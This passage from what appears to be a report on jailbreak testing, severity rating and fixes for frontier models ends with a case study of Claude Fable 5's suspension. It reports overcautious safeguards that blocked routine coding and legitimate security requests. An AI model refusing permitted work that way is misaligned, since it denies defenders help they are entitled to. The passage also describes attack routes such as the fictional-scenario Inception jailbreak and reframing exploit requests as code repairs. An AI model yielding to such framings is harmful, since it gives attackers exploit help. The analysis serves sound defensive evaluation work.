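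The $58 and $278 are what the team spent on random attacks against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who tests one attack at a time and stops at the first that works reliably. Depending on the domain, that cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither range includes biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Grok 4.5 costs less to break by both methods, but only the simple average supports the claim that both models broke for under $300. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that the figures are for an attacker who already has its toolkit.

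The $14,000 figure is calculated differently because nobody found a universal jailbreak whose cost could be measured. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the share that would. At that rate, an attacker would need 333 tries on average, and Timm and colleagues estimate a minimum cost for such a search. Some attackers would pay much less than the average, because at the same rate one in ten would find a working attack within the first 35 tries. The minimum is also the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, so it can't show which is harder to break.

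FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard for all leading models, under which no known or easily discovered attack built from the 67 techniques should reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that developers can meet it with defences other companies already use, such as input and output filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activations. A model that fails the standard has weaknesses its developer could have prevented. Passing is less informative, especially once developers have trained their models on these techniques. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks, so memorising individual prompts won't help much, but the test still wouldn't cover a new technique. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

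### What it means that a model held

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up against 1,500 attacks that FAR.AI had prepared in advance. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target because running them on every request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Their leaderboard is therefore a broad test of fixed attacks, and it doesn't cover attacks on agents because it used only chat messages.

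Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in GPT-5.5. They also found them in GPT-5.6, but FAR.AI found none in either model. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4.8, while Hall's (2026) *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reports that 91 of a bug-bounty firm's known jailbreaks worked on it. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on most requests in a dangerous domain.

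A model can also reveal too much without a jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's biology tests but failed to refuse about a third of SecureBio's high-risk prompts. The best models refuse over 90 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

FAR.AI's automated graders may also have missed some working attacks. Compared with human reviewers, they missed 23.6 percent of successful answers and wrongly accepted 2.3 percent of failed ones. If these error rates held for every attack, one that worked on 90 percent of requests would score only about 69 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. An attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to reach the threshold on average. The graders' miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown, because the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among the 200 answers they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

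These limits make the result weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, but the comparison with Grok and Gemini is still valid. Anyone with the same toolkit and a few hundred dollars would have had a good chance of success against those two models and a poor one against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Checking the attackers and their successes

If no attack succeeds, the safeguards may be strong or the attackers may be weak. Testers can find out which by running the same attacks on a system they know is vulnerable, such as the same model with its filters switched off. Suppose a team fails to get past a new filter in 100 hours, and also fails to get past last year's filter, which other people have broken many times. Its failure against the new filter is then better evidence that the team is weak than that the filter is strong. Even when a strong team finds no successful attack, the test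 can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

Apparent successes also need checking, because an attack program will exploit mistakes in the way it is scored. One program used by Nasr and colleagues was supposed to make a model print a chosen phrase. It earned high scores by repeating a string many times, which made the model likely to echo the string but showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

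Grading errors do more harm in an adaptive test, where a program may use the scores to plan its next attacks. When real successes are rare, failures wrongly graded as successes can outnumber them, and the program may spend most of its time imitating those failures. A person should therefore read the answers graded as successful during the test as well as at the end, and confirm that they would help someone do what the plan describes.

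### When testers have more access than attackers

A developer whose defence fails an adaptive test may reply, with some justification, that real attackers would never have had so much access. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, their search program had access to the filter's confidence in each decision and could try hundreds of attacks without losing an account. Their contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which somebody who hides instructions on a web page normally can't do. A 90 percent success rate under these conditions doesn't mean that 90 percent of attacks on a real product will succeed.

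The defences also failed when attackers knew less about them. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute request, to see whether outside text is controlling its actions. Against one model protected by MELON, a search run without any knowledge of the defence succeeded 76 percent of the time, and full knowledge raised the rate to 95 percent. The contestants broke every challenge without being told which defences they faced, or whether there were any.

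Attackers can also often get more access than the developer expects. Someone who wants to attack a shop's assistant may be able to subscribe to the same product, set up a copy and practise on it without alerting the shop. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works, because designs tend to leak and are hard to replace afterwards.

Attackers also have much more time than testers. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one developer reports that the longest continuous access it gave any outside tester before release was two to three weeks. Giving testers more access than customers have partly makes up for the short time. Testers can measure how much the extra access matters by running the test twice, once with an ordinary customer's access and once with full knowledge of the safeguards. If attacks succeed 5 percent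 of the time with customer access and 90 percent with full knowledge, the system depends on keeping its design secret, and the developer should plan for the design becoming public.

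## Responding to a reported attack: rating it, fixing it and testing the fix

When somebody reports a working attack, the developer has to reproduce it, rate it, contain it, fix it, test the fix and watch for the attack to return. But if the attack gives people something very dangerous, the developer should contain it first and rate it afterwards.

### Reproducing and containing the attack

A jailbreak is harder to reproduce than most software faults because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. If an attack works one time in twenty, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing it fail every time and may wrongly close the report. The developer would need 59 tries for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The developer also has to use the model version and product named in the report, because the same prompt may fail in the chat app and work through the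 programming interface.

Once the attack works, the developer can switch the layers off one at a time to find out which failed. An expert should also read the answer, since a model can confidently give wrong instructions. The developer and the person who reported the attack may then disagree. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle because the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is.

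The developer should also search its records for earlier uses of the attack. There may be time for a careful repair if the only match is the researcher who reported it, but not if 300 accounts have used it since last week.

To contain an attack, a developer can suspend accounts, block the reported wording, tighten a classifier, switch off the feature the attack uses or send the affected requests to a weaker model. In the worst case, it can take the model offline. These measures are crude, but a developer can tolerate more false positives for three days than it could for a year. Delay can also lead to government restrictions. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after Anthropic did not immediately fix a reported jailbreak and disable access to the model.

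### Anthropic's severity scale

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed a shared way of rating jailbreaks, and in July it published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels: 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a low one.

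The rater first scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes much effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
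| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

A jailbreak can score high on one of capability gain and ease of weaponization and low on the other, because the first concerns skill in hacking and the second concerns skill in using language models. For example, a jailbreak may take a specialist a week to set up and then produce attacks that impress professional hackers. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If the model lists ten supposed vulnerabilities and only one is real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick it out.

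If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, which the rater may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced one very dangerous result, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software, even if it rarely works. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Or it may be much worse when combined with another open finding.

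Raters need the option to raise the level because the scores are added together. A jailbreak that gives experts a great deal of help, but is narrow, awkward and secret, can have the same total as one that gives a little help and is easy, broad and public. Most people would worry more about the first if someone had just used it to find a way into the software of every hospital. Lowering the level is banned because the developer usually does the rating and has a commercial interest in a low number.

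Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. In three examples, somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool could find it then, so the jailbreak is rated more severe. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in all three examples, but in the third the capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak drops to level 0.

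### What a comparison with existing tools leaves out

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, also proposed a rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, names three factors: how much capability the attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. These closely match the first three of Anthropic's axes but leave out discoverability, which can change fastest because a secret jailbreak becomes public as soon as somebody posts it. Omitting it makes a rating more stable but less informative about how urgent the repair is. The main advantage of a forum's scale is that several companies might use it, and a government could then compare their reports.

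Ferreira likens the forum's proposal to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's scale with CVSS and two other systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. SSVC uses a series of questions to help a security team decide what to do, such as act at once or wait for the next routine update. Security teams wanted EPSS and SSVC because severity alone is a poor guide to what to fix first. A moderate flaw that criminals are using today may be more urgent than a severe one that nobody has exploited. The same is true of jailbreaks, so a developer should report a jailbreak's severity level together with how much its records show the jailbreak has been used.

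Log4Shell has had a CVSS score of 10 since 2021. A jailbreak's score on Anthropic's scale, by contrast, can fall because of something that happens elsewhere. If a rival releases a model with the same hacking skills and no safeguards, jailbreaks that unlock those skills add nothing to what attackers already have. They then fall to level 0, even though the release has left attackers better off.

The effect is strongest when one jailbreak works on many companies' models. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, described a jailbreak named Inception that relies on fictional scenarios. The same wording got past the safeguards of eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If a jailbroken rival counts as an existing tool, each of the eight companies could rate Inception at zero by pointing to the other seven. Raters should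 therefore compare a jailbreak with tools that need no jailbreak.

An attack can also score zero because the reporter was careful. A responsible researcher who finds a way past every safeguard may demonstrate it on an old, well-known flaw because that does no harm. The demonstration gives no capability gain, but the same technique might give an attacker new capabilities. The developer should therefore test the technique privately on more dangerous requests and rate the worst thing it can do.

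A capability-gain score can also understate total harm. A jailbreak that only helps beginners do what experts can already do will score low, but if 10,000 beginners use it, it may do more harm than one that helps a single expert. A rating is more useful if it includes the date and lists the tools used for comparison, and the developer should redo it whenever a stronger model comes out.

### Five kinds of fix

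We can compare the possible fixes using the bakery chatbot from the beginning of this report, which gave away its secret bread recipe in a bedtime story about an old baker and an apprentice.

The quickest fix is to block the reported wording. The bakery adds a rule against stories in which an old baker teaches an apprentice. This stops everybody who copies the prompt from the internet, which may be most attackers, and hardly affects honest customers. But a customer who changes the baker to a miller still gets the recipe.

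The bakery could instead have a language model write a thousand similar requests, as plays, letters, songs and stories about millers, and train a classifier on them. This covers much more of the attack family, but the classifier may still miss a disguise that the generated requests don't include, such as a crossword whose solutions are the ingredients.

Widening the blocked zone means refusing more requests that are close to the forbidden subject. The bakery's chatbot now refuses every question about quantities of flour. This may also stop the crossword attack, which nobody had anticipated. But it prevents the mother of an allergic child from finding out how much wheat is in a roll, and it doesn't stop an attacker who replaces "flour" with a code word.

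Anthropic's four groups of cybersecurity requests show what such a zone contains in practice. Its classifiers should block the first two groups, which are prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing a working attack on a known flaw. Professional security testers develop such attacks every day, but Anthropic intends to block this work until it can better restrict access to users it knows are legitimate. The third group, low-risk dual uses such as finding flaws that other tools can also find, overlaps heavily with the safety margin described earlier. The fourth group is benign and includes debugging and repairing known flaws, but the classifiers still block some of these requests by mistake. When a developer widens the zone, it covers more requests from the third and fourth groups.

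A design change can remove the weakness that a whole family of attacks exploits. The bakery could add a program that compares every answer with the recipe before the customer sees it. The form of the request, such as a story or a crossword, would no longer matter, so attackers would have to disguise the answer instead. Anthropic made this kind of change when it replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both together. Such changes take longer than adding training examples, and they can make the system more expensive to run.

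Finally, the bakery can delete the recipe from the chatbot's instructions. A jailbreak can't extract a recipe the chatbot doesn't have, so this fix covers every attack family, including those not yet invented. But the bakery's own staff can no longer look up the recipe through the chatbot. This may be a small loss for a recipe, but in cybersecurity the dangerous ability and the useful one are often the same. Willison (2026) quotes an argument from the dispute over Fable 5 that the reported prompts worked because they asked the model to find and fix bugs, and that a model without this ability is worse at repairing software. A company in this position can keep the ability and limit who has access to it.

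### Rapid Response and what came after it

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, compared five ways for a developer to defend a model using generated variants of an attack. They started with as little as one example of each jailbreak strategy, and a language model wrote many more attacks like it, a step they call "proliferation". Training an input classifier on the generated attacks worked best.

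With one example per strategy, this cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the strategies, which the classifier hadn't seen, the factor was more than 15. An attack that originally worked 60 percent of the time would work 0.25 percent of the time after a 240-fold reduction, and 4 percent after a 15-fold reduction. The results depended heavily on how good the generating model was and how many variants it wrote.

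The models in these tests are long out of date, and today's language models should write better variants, but the difference between the two factors is still instructive. The fix almost eliminated the familiar attacks but was about sixteen times less effective, measured by these factors, against altered versions of them. The altered attacks were still related to strategies in the training data, so the factor of 15 doesn't predict how well the fix would work against a novel attack.

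Researchers have since looked for ways to respond with broader examples or less retraining. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote plain-language rules about what is forbidden and what is allowed, and had a language model turn them into training examples. To cover a new threat, the developer changes the rules and generates new examples, which can include kinds of request that nobody has reported. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a searchable collection of known attacks outside the classifier. When a request arrives, the system looks up the most similar attacks and uses them to infer what the user really wants. A developer can add a newly reported attack to the collection without retraining anything. Both methods speed up the response, but an attack that resembles nothing in the rules or the collection can still get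 through.

### A retest in four parts

To test a fix, the developer needs the reported attack, variants not used to make the fix, attackers who try to get around it, and harmless traffic. In an invented example, a developer trains a classifier on generated variants of a reported jailbreak and compares the system before and after adding it.

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts of the reported type | 700 succeed | 6 succeed (99.4% blocked) |
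| 500 held-out variants | 300 succeed | 40 succeed (92% blocked) |
| Three teams new to the system, up to 40 hours each | All succeed within 2 hours | Two succeed, after 9 and 31 hours |
| Harmless requests | 0.5% blocked | 1.2% blocked |

The top row supports the claim that the fix works against the reported attack. Allowing for chance, between 0.2 and 1.3 percent of such prompts still get through, so people who copy the jailbreak from a website will usually fail. The developer should run the six successful prompts again. If they got through by chance, most will fail the next time, but if they succeed every time, attackers will soon be copying them.

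Held-out variants get through 8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval about 6 to 11), 13 times as often as the reported type. If the tries are independent, someone who keeps rewording the attack has an even chance of succeeding within nine tries. The fix therefore works against much of the attack family but hasn't removed the weakness. We can call this an improvement only because we know that 300 variants worked before the fix. If only 45 had worked, the fix would have done almost nothing beyond the reported wording, and the developer could still have announced that it blocks 92 percent of variants.

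The developer should also check which disguises the 40 successes use. If they all share the same two, it knows what to repair next.

The three teams should receive the original report and a description of the fix. Their results show that the fix has slowed the attack. Every team needed at most two hours before the fix, and the median is now 31 hours, counting the team that ran out of time. Two teams still succeeded, which is enough to refute a claim that the fix has eliminated the vulnerability, but three teams are too few to estimate what share of attackers would succeed.

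At ten million requests a day, the small increase in the rate of blocked harmless requests means 120,000 refusals instead of 50,000. The additional 70,000 may affect the same people every day. If the fix affects only cybersecurity questions, and these make up 2 percent of the traffic, it blocks an additional 70,000 of 200,000 requests, or 35 percent, which an overall rate would hide. The test sample also has to be large enough to detect the increase. Among 5,000 harmless requests, the two rates would produce about 25 and 60 refusals, which is a clear difference. Among 500, they would produce about three and six, which could easily be chance.

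With these results, the developer could release the fix as a stopgap and say that it stops nearly all copies of the attack and most rewordings, but not that the attack no longer works. The developer would also have reason to start working on a design change, because training on more examples would probably make the safeguard block even more harmless requests.

After the release, the developer keeps searching new conversations for the attack and its variants, and adds the reported prompts to a set of tests that it runs on every later version. It repeats the tests because a new model may have learnt its refusals from different data, and a new product may lack the classifier that protected the old model.

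### How a retest can mislead

The most common mistake is to test a fix on the examples used to make it. Splitting the generated variants at random into training and test sets helps less than one might think, because if a program wrote thirty versions of each story, nearly every story in the test set will have close variants in the training set. It is better to hold out whole types of disguise, or to have different people write the test variants, and to set the test examples aside before work on the fix begins.

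The developer also needs a new set of held-out variants for each round of testing. Suppose it trains the classifier on the 40 variants that got through and repeats the test. The success rate falls from 8 to 1 percent, but the developer has now used the test variants to make the fix, so the new rate is little evidence of how well the classifier would block other variants.

A fix can also create new faults. In the experiment by Ehghaghi and colleagues, extra safety training made a small model harder to break with one attack but nearly doubled the success rate of another. Changes to the surrounding software carry similar risks. Suppose attackers hide requests in rare languages, so a developer has every message translated into English before the classifier reads it. Attackers may then look for phrases that the translator garbles but the main model understands. After every fix, a developer should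 therefore rerun the old attacks, including those unrelated to the latest report, and ask the new teams to look for weaknesses in the fix itself.

### Reports that go unanswered

A developer that ignores a report won't rate the attack, fix it or test the fix. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests many companies' models before release, and he knows people at most of those companies. Even so, the companies dispute how severe FAR.AI's findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on any finding.

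In ordinary software security, a researcher who finds a flaw often gives the company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix it before publishing the details. The deadline pressures the company, and publication lets users protect themselves by installing an update or switching the program off. This approach works less well for jailbreaks, because users can't repair a chatbot's safeguards and attackers can use a published prompt immediately. A researcher can avoid some of this harm by publishing only the type of attack and its results, but then outsiders can't check the claim.

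A complaint by the researcher David Kuszmar shows how a report can go wrong after the company has accepted it. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item of December 5, covers the complaint and cites the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In July, the magazine had published Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), which described several weaknesses that affected nearly all major language models and called for slower deployment and more openness.

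According to iGuRu.gr, Kuszmar found seven jailbreaks that got models to give out information on subjects such as petrol bombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment. Two worked on Claude, and Kuszmar reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock-market launch, Kuszmar retried one of the two, Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. CERT/CC had described Inception more than a year and a half earlier. Kuszmar also complains that Anthropic didn't answer later messages about it.

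This is Kuszmar's account, and "resolved" could mean several things. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness in one model and lost the fix in a later one. It may have made the attack succeed less often without stopping it, so a few repeated tries could still work. Or it may have closed the report because it thought the answers did little harm. That would be defensible for a petrol bomb, since instructions are easy to find elsewhere, but less so for uranium enrichment if the advice was useful. We can't tell from the complaint alone which of these happened or how often the prompts work.

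But if Kuszmar is right that the original prompts still worked, the failure is in the easiest part of the retest. A vague status such as "resolved" also makes it hard for a reporter to know whether to object. The company could instead give the versions it tested, the success rate before and after the fix, and the date of the last test. It could also send the prompts from every closed report to each new model, a hundred times each, at very little cost. If an old jailbreak had started working again, the company would then find out before the person who first reported it did.

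## A worked case: Claude Fable 5, June and July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards and the US government intervened. While the model was unavailable, the company, the government and outside experts disagreed about whether the attack was dangerous. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

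### Testing before the release

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations that defend important software. The two differ only in their safeguards, which matter because the underlying model is good at writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack a program). In Anthropic's test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over such work from Fable 5.

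According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak. The system card gives the main results.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
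| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's attack program | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
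| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |

The "over 1,000 hours" in the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), come from the public bounty. Participants spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier but a different version of the filter that reads the model's activations. Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts, which works out to 36 seconds per attempt. Unlike many real attackers, participants couldn't automate their attacks, or go back a step after a block and try something else.

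The AI Security Institute's result is the most worrying in the table. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. They were still working on it when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that its methods were new to this setting, so the time it took isn't a measure of how strong the safeguards are.

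Whether this was nearly a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Anthropic's announcement defines one as anything that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, and says the institute "made progress towards one". The institute's attack might have counted as universal on its first day under FAR.AI's looser standard, which requires success on only three quarters of the requests in one dangerous domain.

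### What Amazon's researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped create Microsoft's first bug bounties, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described it in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to look for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to repair the code, it did. They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, working by hand in several steps.

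Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes the result sound more serious. It reports that the researchers got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how one could be exploited. The two accounts may describe the same output, because a script that tests a repair often has to try the attack the repair is meant to stop.

A request to repair code is as ambiguous as the hospital administrator's question. Before release, though, testers had mostly worked on plainly offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or taking over a computer. One outside firm, ALICE, noticed that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks on Anthropic's list, so the safeguards had held by the measure everyone was using.

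Anthropic's main claim from the tests was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's technique was narrow, so it didn't contradict that claim either. The government shut down the model over a kind of failure that Anthropic had openly said it expected.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

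### The dispute over severity

The government's order didn't explain its concern in detail. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If that is right, anyone with the workaround had access to Mythos 5. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

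Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that as far as it knew only one possible jailbreak was involved, and that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already public. It later tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the one exploit demonstration.

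Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a jailbreak. In her view, finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. She said the signers she had spoken to hadn't read Amazon's report, so their signatures are evidence of how much defenders valued the model, but hardly any evidence about the attack.

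Some people also doubted the government's motives. The Miami Herald cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 itself and approved its release. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. CNAS attributes the order to Anthropic's failure to act on the jailbreak at once, which would explain it without hostility as a motive.

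Anthropic's account of the severity has more evidence behind it than the government's. Anthropic names the models it compared, while the government has given no example of an ability that the technique unlocked and other models lacked. But the comparison came from the company whose product was at stake, and outsiders can't repeat it without Amazon's prompts and code samples.

It also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained from known and planted flaws, not the most the technique could obtain. Mythos 5 is about ten times as good as Opus 4.8 at writing Firefox exploits, so the main question is whether the same kind of request, applied to much harder code, would get Fable 5 to reveal flaws that weaker models miss. The government's description is close to the truth if it would, while Anthropic's is close to the truth if the classifiers intervene as the work gets harder. Anthropic states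 that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its post includes no results for harder code.

If Anthropic is right that the attack added nothing to existing tools, the attack gets the lowest rating on the company's severity scale. But according to Anthropic's list of what its classifiers should block, Fable 5 gave Amazon's researchers one piece of code that should have been blocked, along with a good deal of help that it was meant to give. Anthropic treats the whole finding as minor, which seems fair for an exploit that Haiku 4.5 could also write, though the safeguard did fail in a small way.

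### The new classifier

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the department saying it evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. According to DW, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, and Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that the department reserved the right to bring the controls back. Because the settlement included these other terms, the decision to lift the controls isn't a test result for the classifier.

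A full retest would cover the reported attack, variants of it, new attackers and harmless requests. Anthropic's post contains something on three of these.

| Part of the retest | What Anthropic published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The reported attack | Blocked in over 99% of cases | Number of trials, success rate before the fix, definition of a case |
| Variants kept out of training | Nothing | Everything |
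| New attackers | Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong" | Methods, hours, access and findings |
| Harmless requests | The classifier flags more of them in routine coding and debugging | The rate before and after |

The figure of over 99 percent suggests only that somebody who copies Amazon's technique will usually fail. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't tell how precise the figure is. If the safeguard blocked 199 of 200 attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as 2.8 percent. If it blocked 1,990 of 2,000, the upper limit would be about 0.9 percent. Anthropic adds that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker, but doesn't make clear whether this applies to all of them.

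At a failure rate of 1 percent, someone who kept retrying would have an even chance of success within 69 tries, unless the failures were all on the same few pieces of code. A list of the cases that got through would show whether they were.

The figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks variants of the technique. The technique works because the model has to identify what is wrong with code to repair it, and many other ordinary programming jobs require the same. A classifier that has learnt to recognise one such job may not recognise another. If the failure rate rose as steeply for altered versions as it did in *Rapid Response*, a 1 percent rate for the reported technique would mean 16 percent for variants, though that study tested different attacks on much older models. Anthropic may well have tested variants, since it had more than two weeks and the government's help, but readers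 can't give it credit for results it hasn't published.

The figure also doesn't measure how well the safeguards stop unrelated attacks, and Fable 5's own record shows that a high score on one attack doesn't carry over to another. Before the release, Anthropic tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of tasks about exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The original safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, or 99.3 percent, yet Amazon's researchers got past those same safeguards by asking for a repair. An obvious test of the new version would have been to rerun the AI Security Institute's jailbreak, which was broader than Amazon's, judging by the published descriptions, but the post on the model's return doesn't mention doing so.

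The government's endorsement is some evidence that Fable 5 was well protected throughout, but not that the new classifier improved its protection, because the praise covers both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both versions. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, attributes the phrase "extraordinarily strong" to the researchers, but in Anthropic's post the company uses the phrase itself and says the researchers agree.

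### What a blocked request costs

When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Anthropic's own test, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit, so for the code in Amazon's report, a block may not hinder an attacker at all. The fix can reduce harm only where Fable 5 would have done better than Opus 4.8, which is on the harder code, and Anthropic gives no results for that code.

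Honest programmers face the same kind of loss. They still get their bugs fixed, but by a weaker model. Many were already annoyed. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that figure averages all subjects. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports complaints from security researchers that the model balked at reading a blog post and at a request to "write secure code". Even before the new classifier, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

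Anthropic admits that the classifier made this worse for routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say by how much. If it flags an additional 1 percent of coding requests, a programmer who sends 100 a day loses the better model about once a day. At 0.01 percent, that happens about once in 100 working days. Either rate is consistent with what Anthropic published, and the higher one would be too much disruption to justify blocking something that Haiku 4.5 can do.

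Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed, and any attempt would only weaken the model for defense". Anthropic admitted that its attempt did weaken the model for defense. Whether it fixed the behaviour depends on what counts as a fix. Anthropic showed that it could block a particular way of asking, which was enough to get the model back on sale, but not that it could distinguish attackers who want code repaired from everyone else who does. In July Moussouris was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

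The extra false positives seem to have been temporary. Anthropic says the safeguards on the successor model, Fable 5.1, produce fewer of them than Fable 5's did at launch, though it kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

### Other claims against the model

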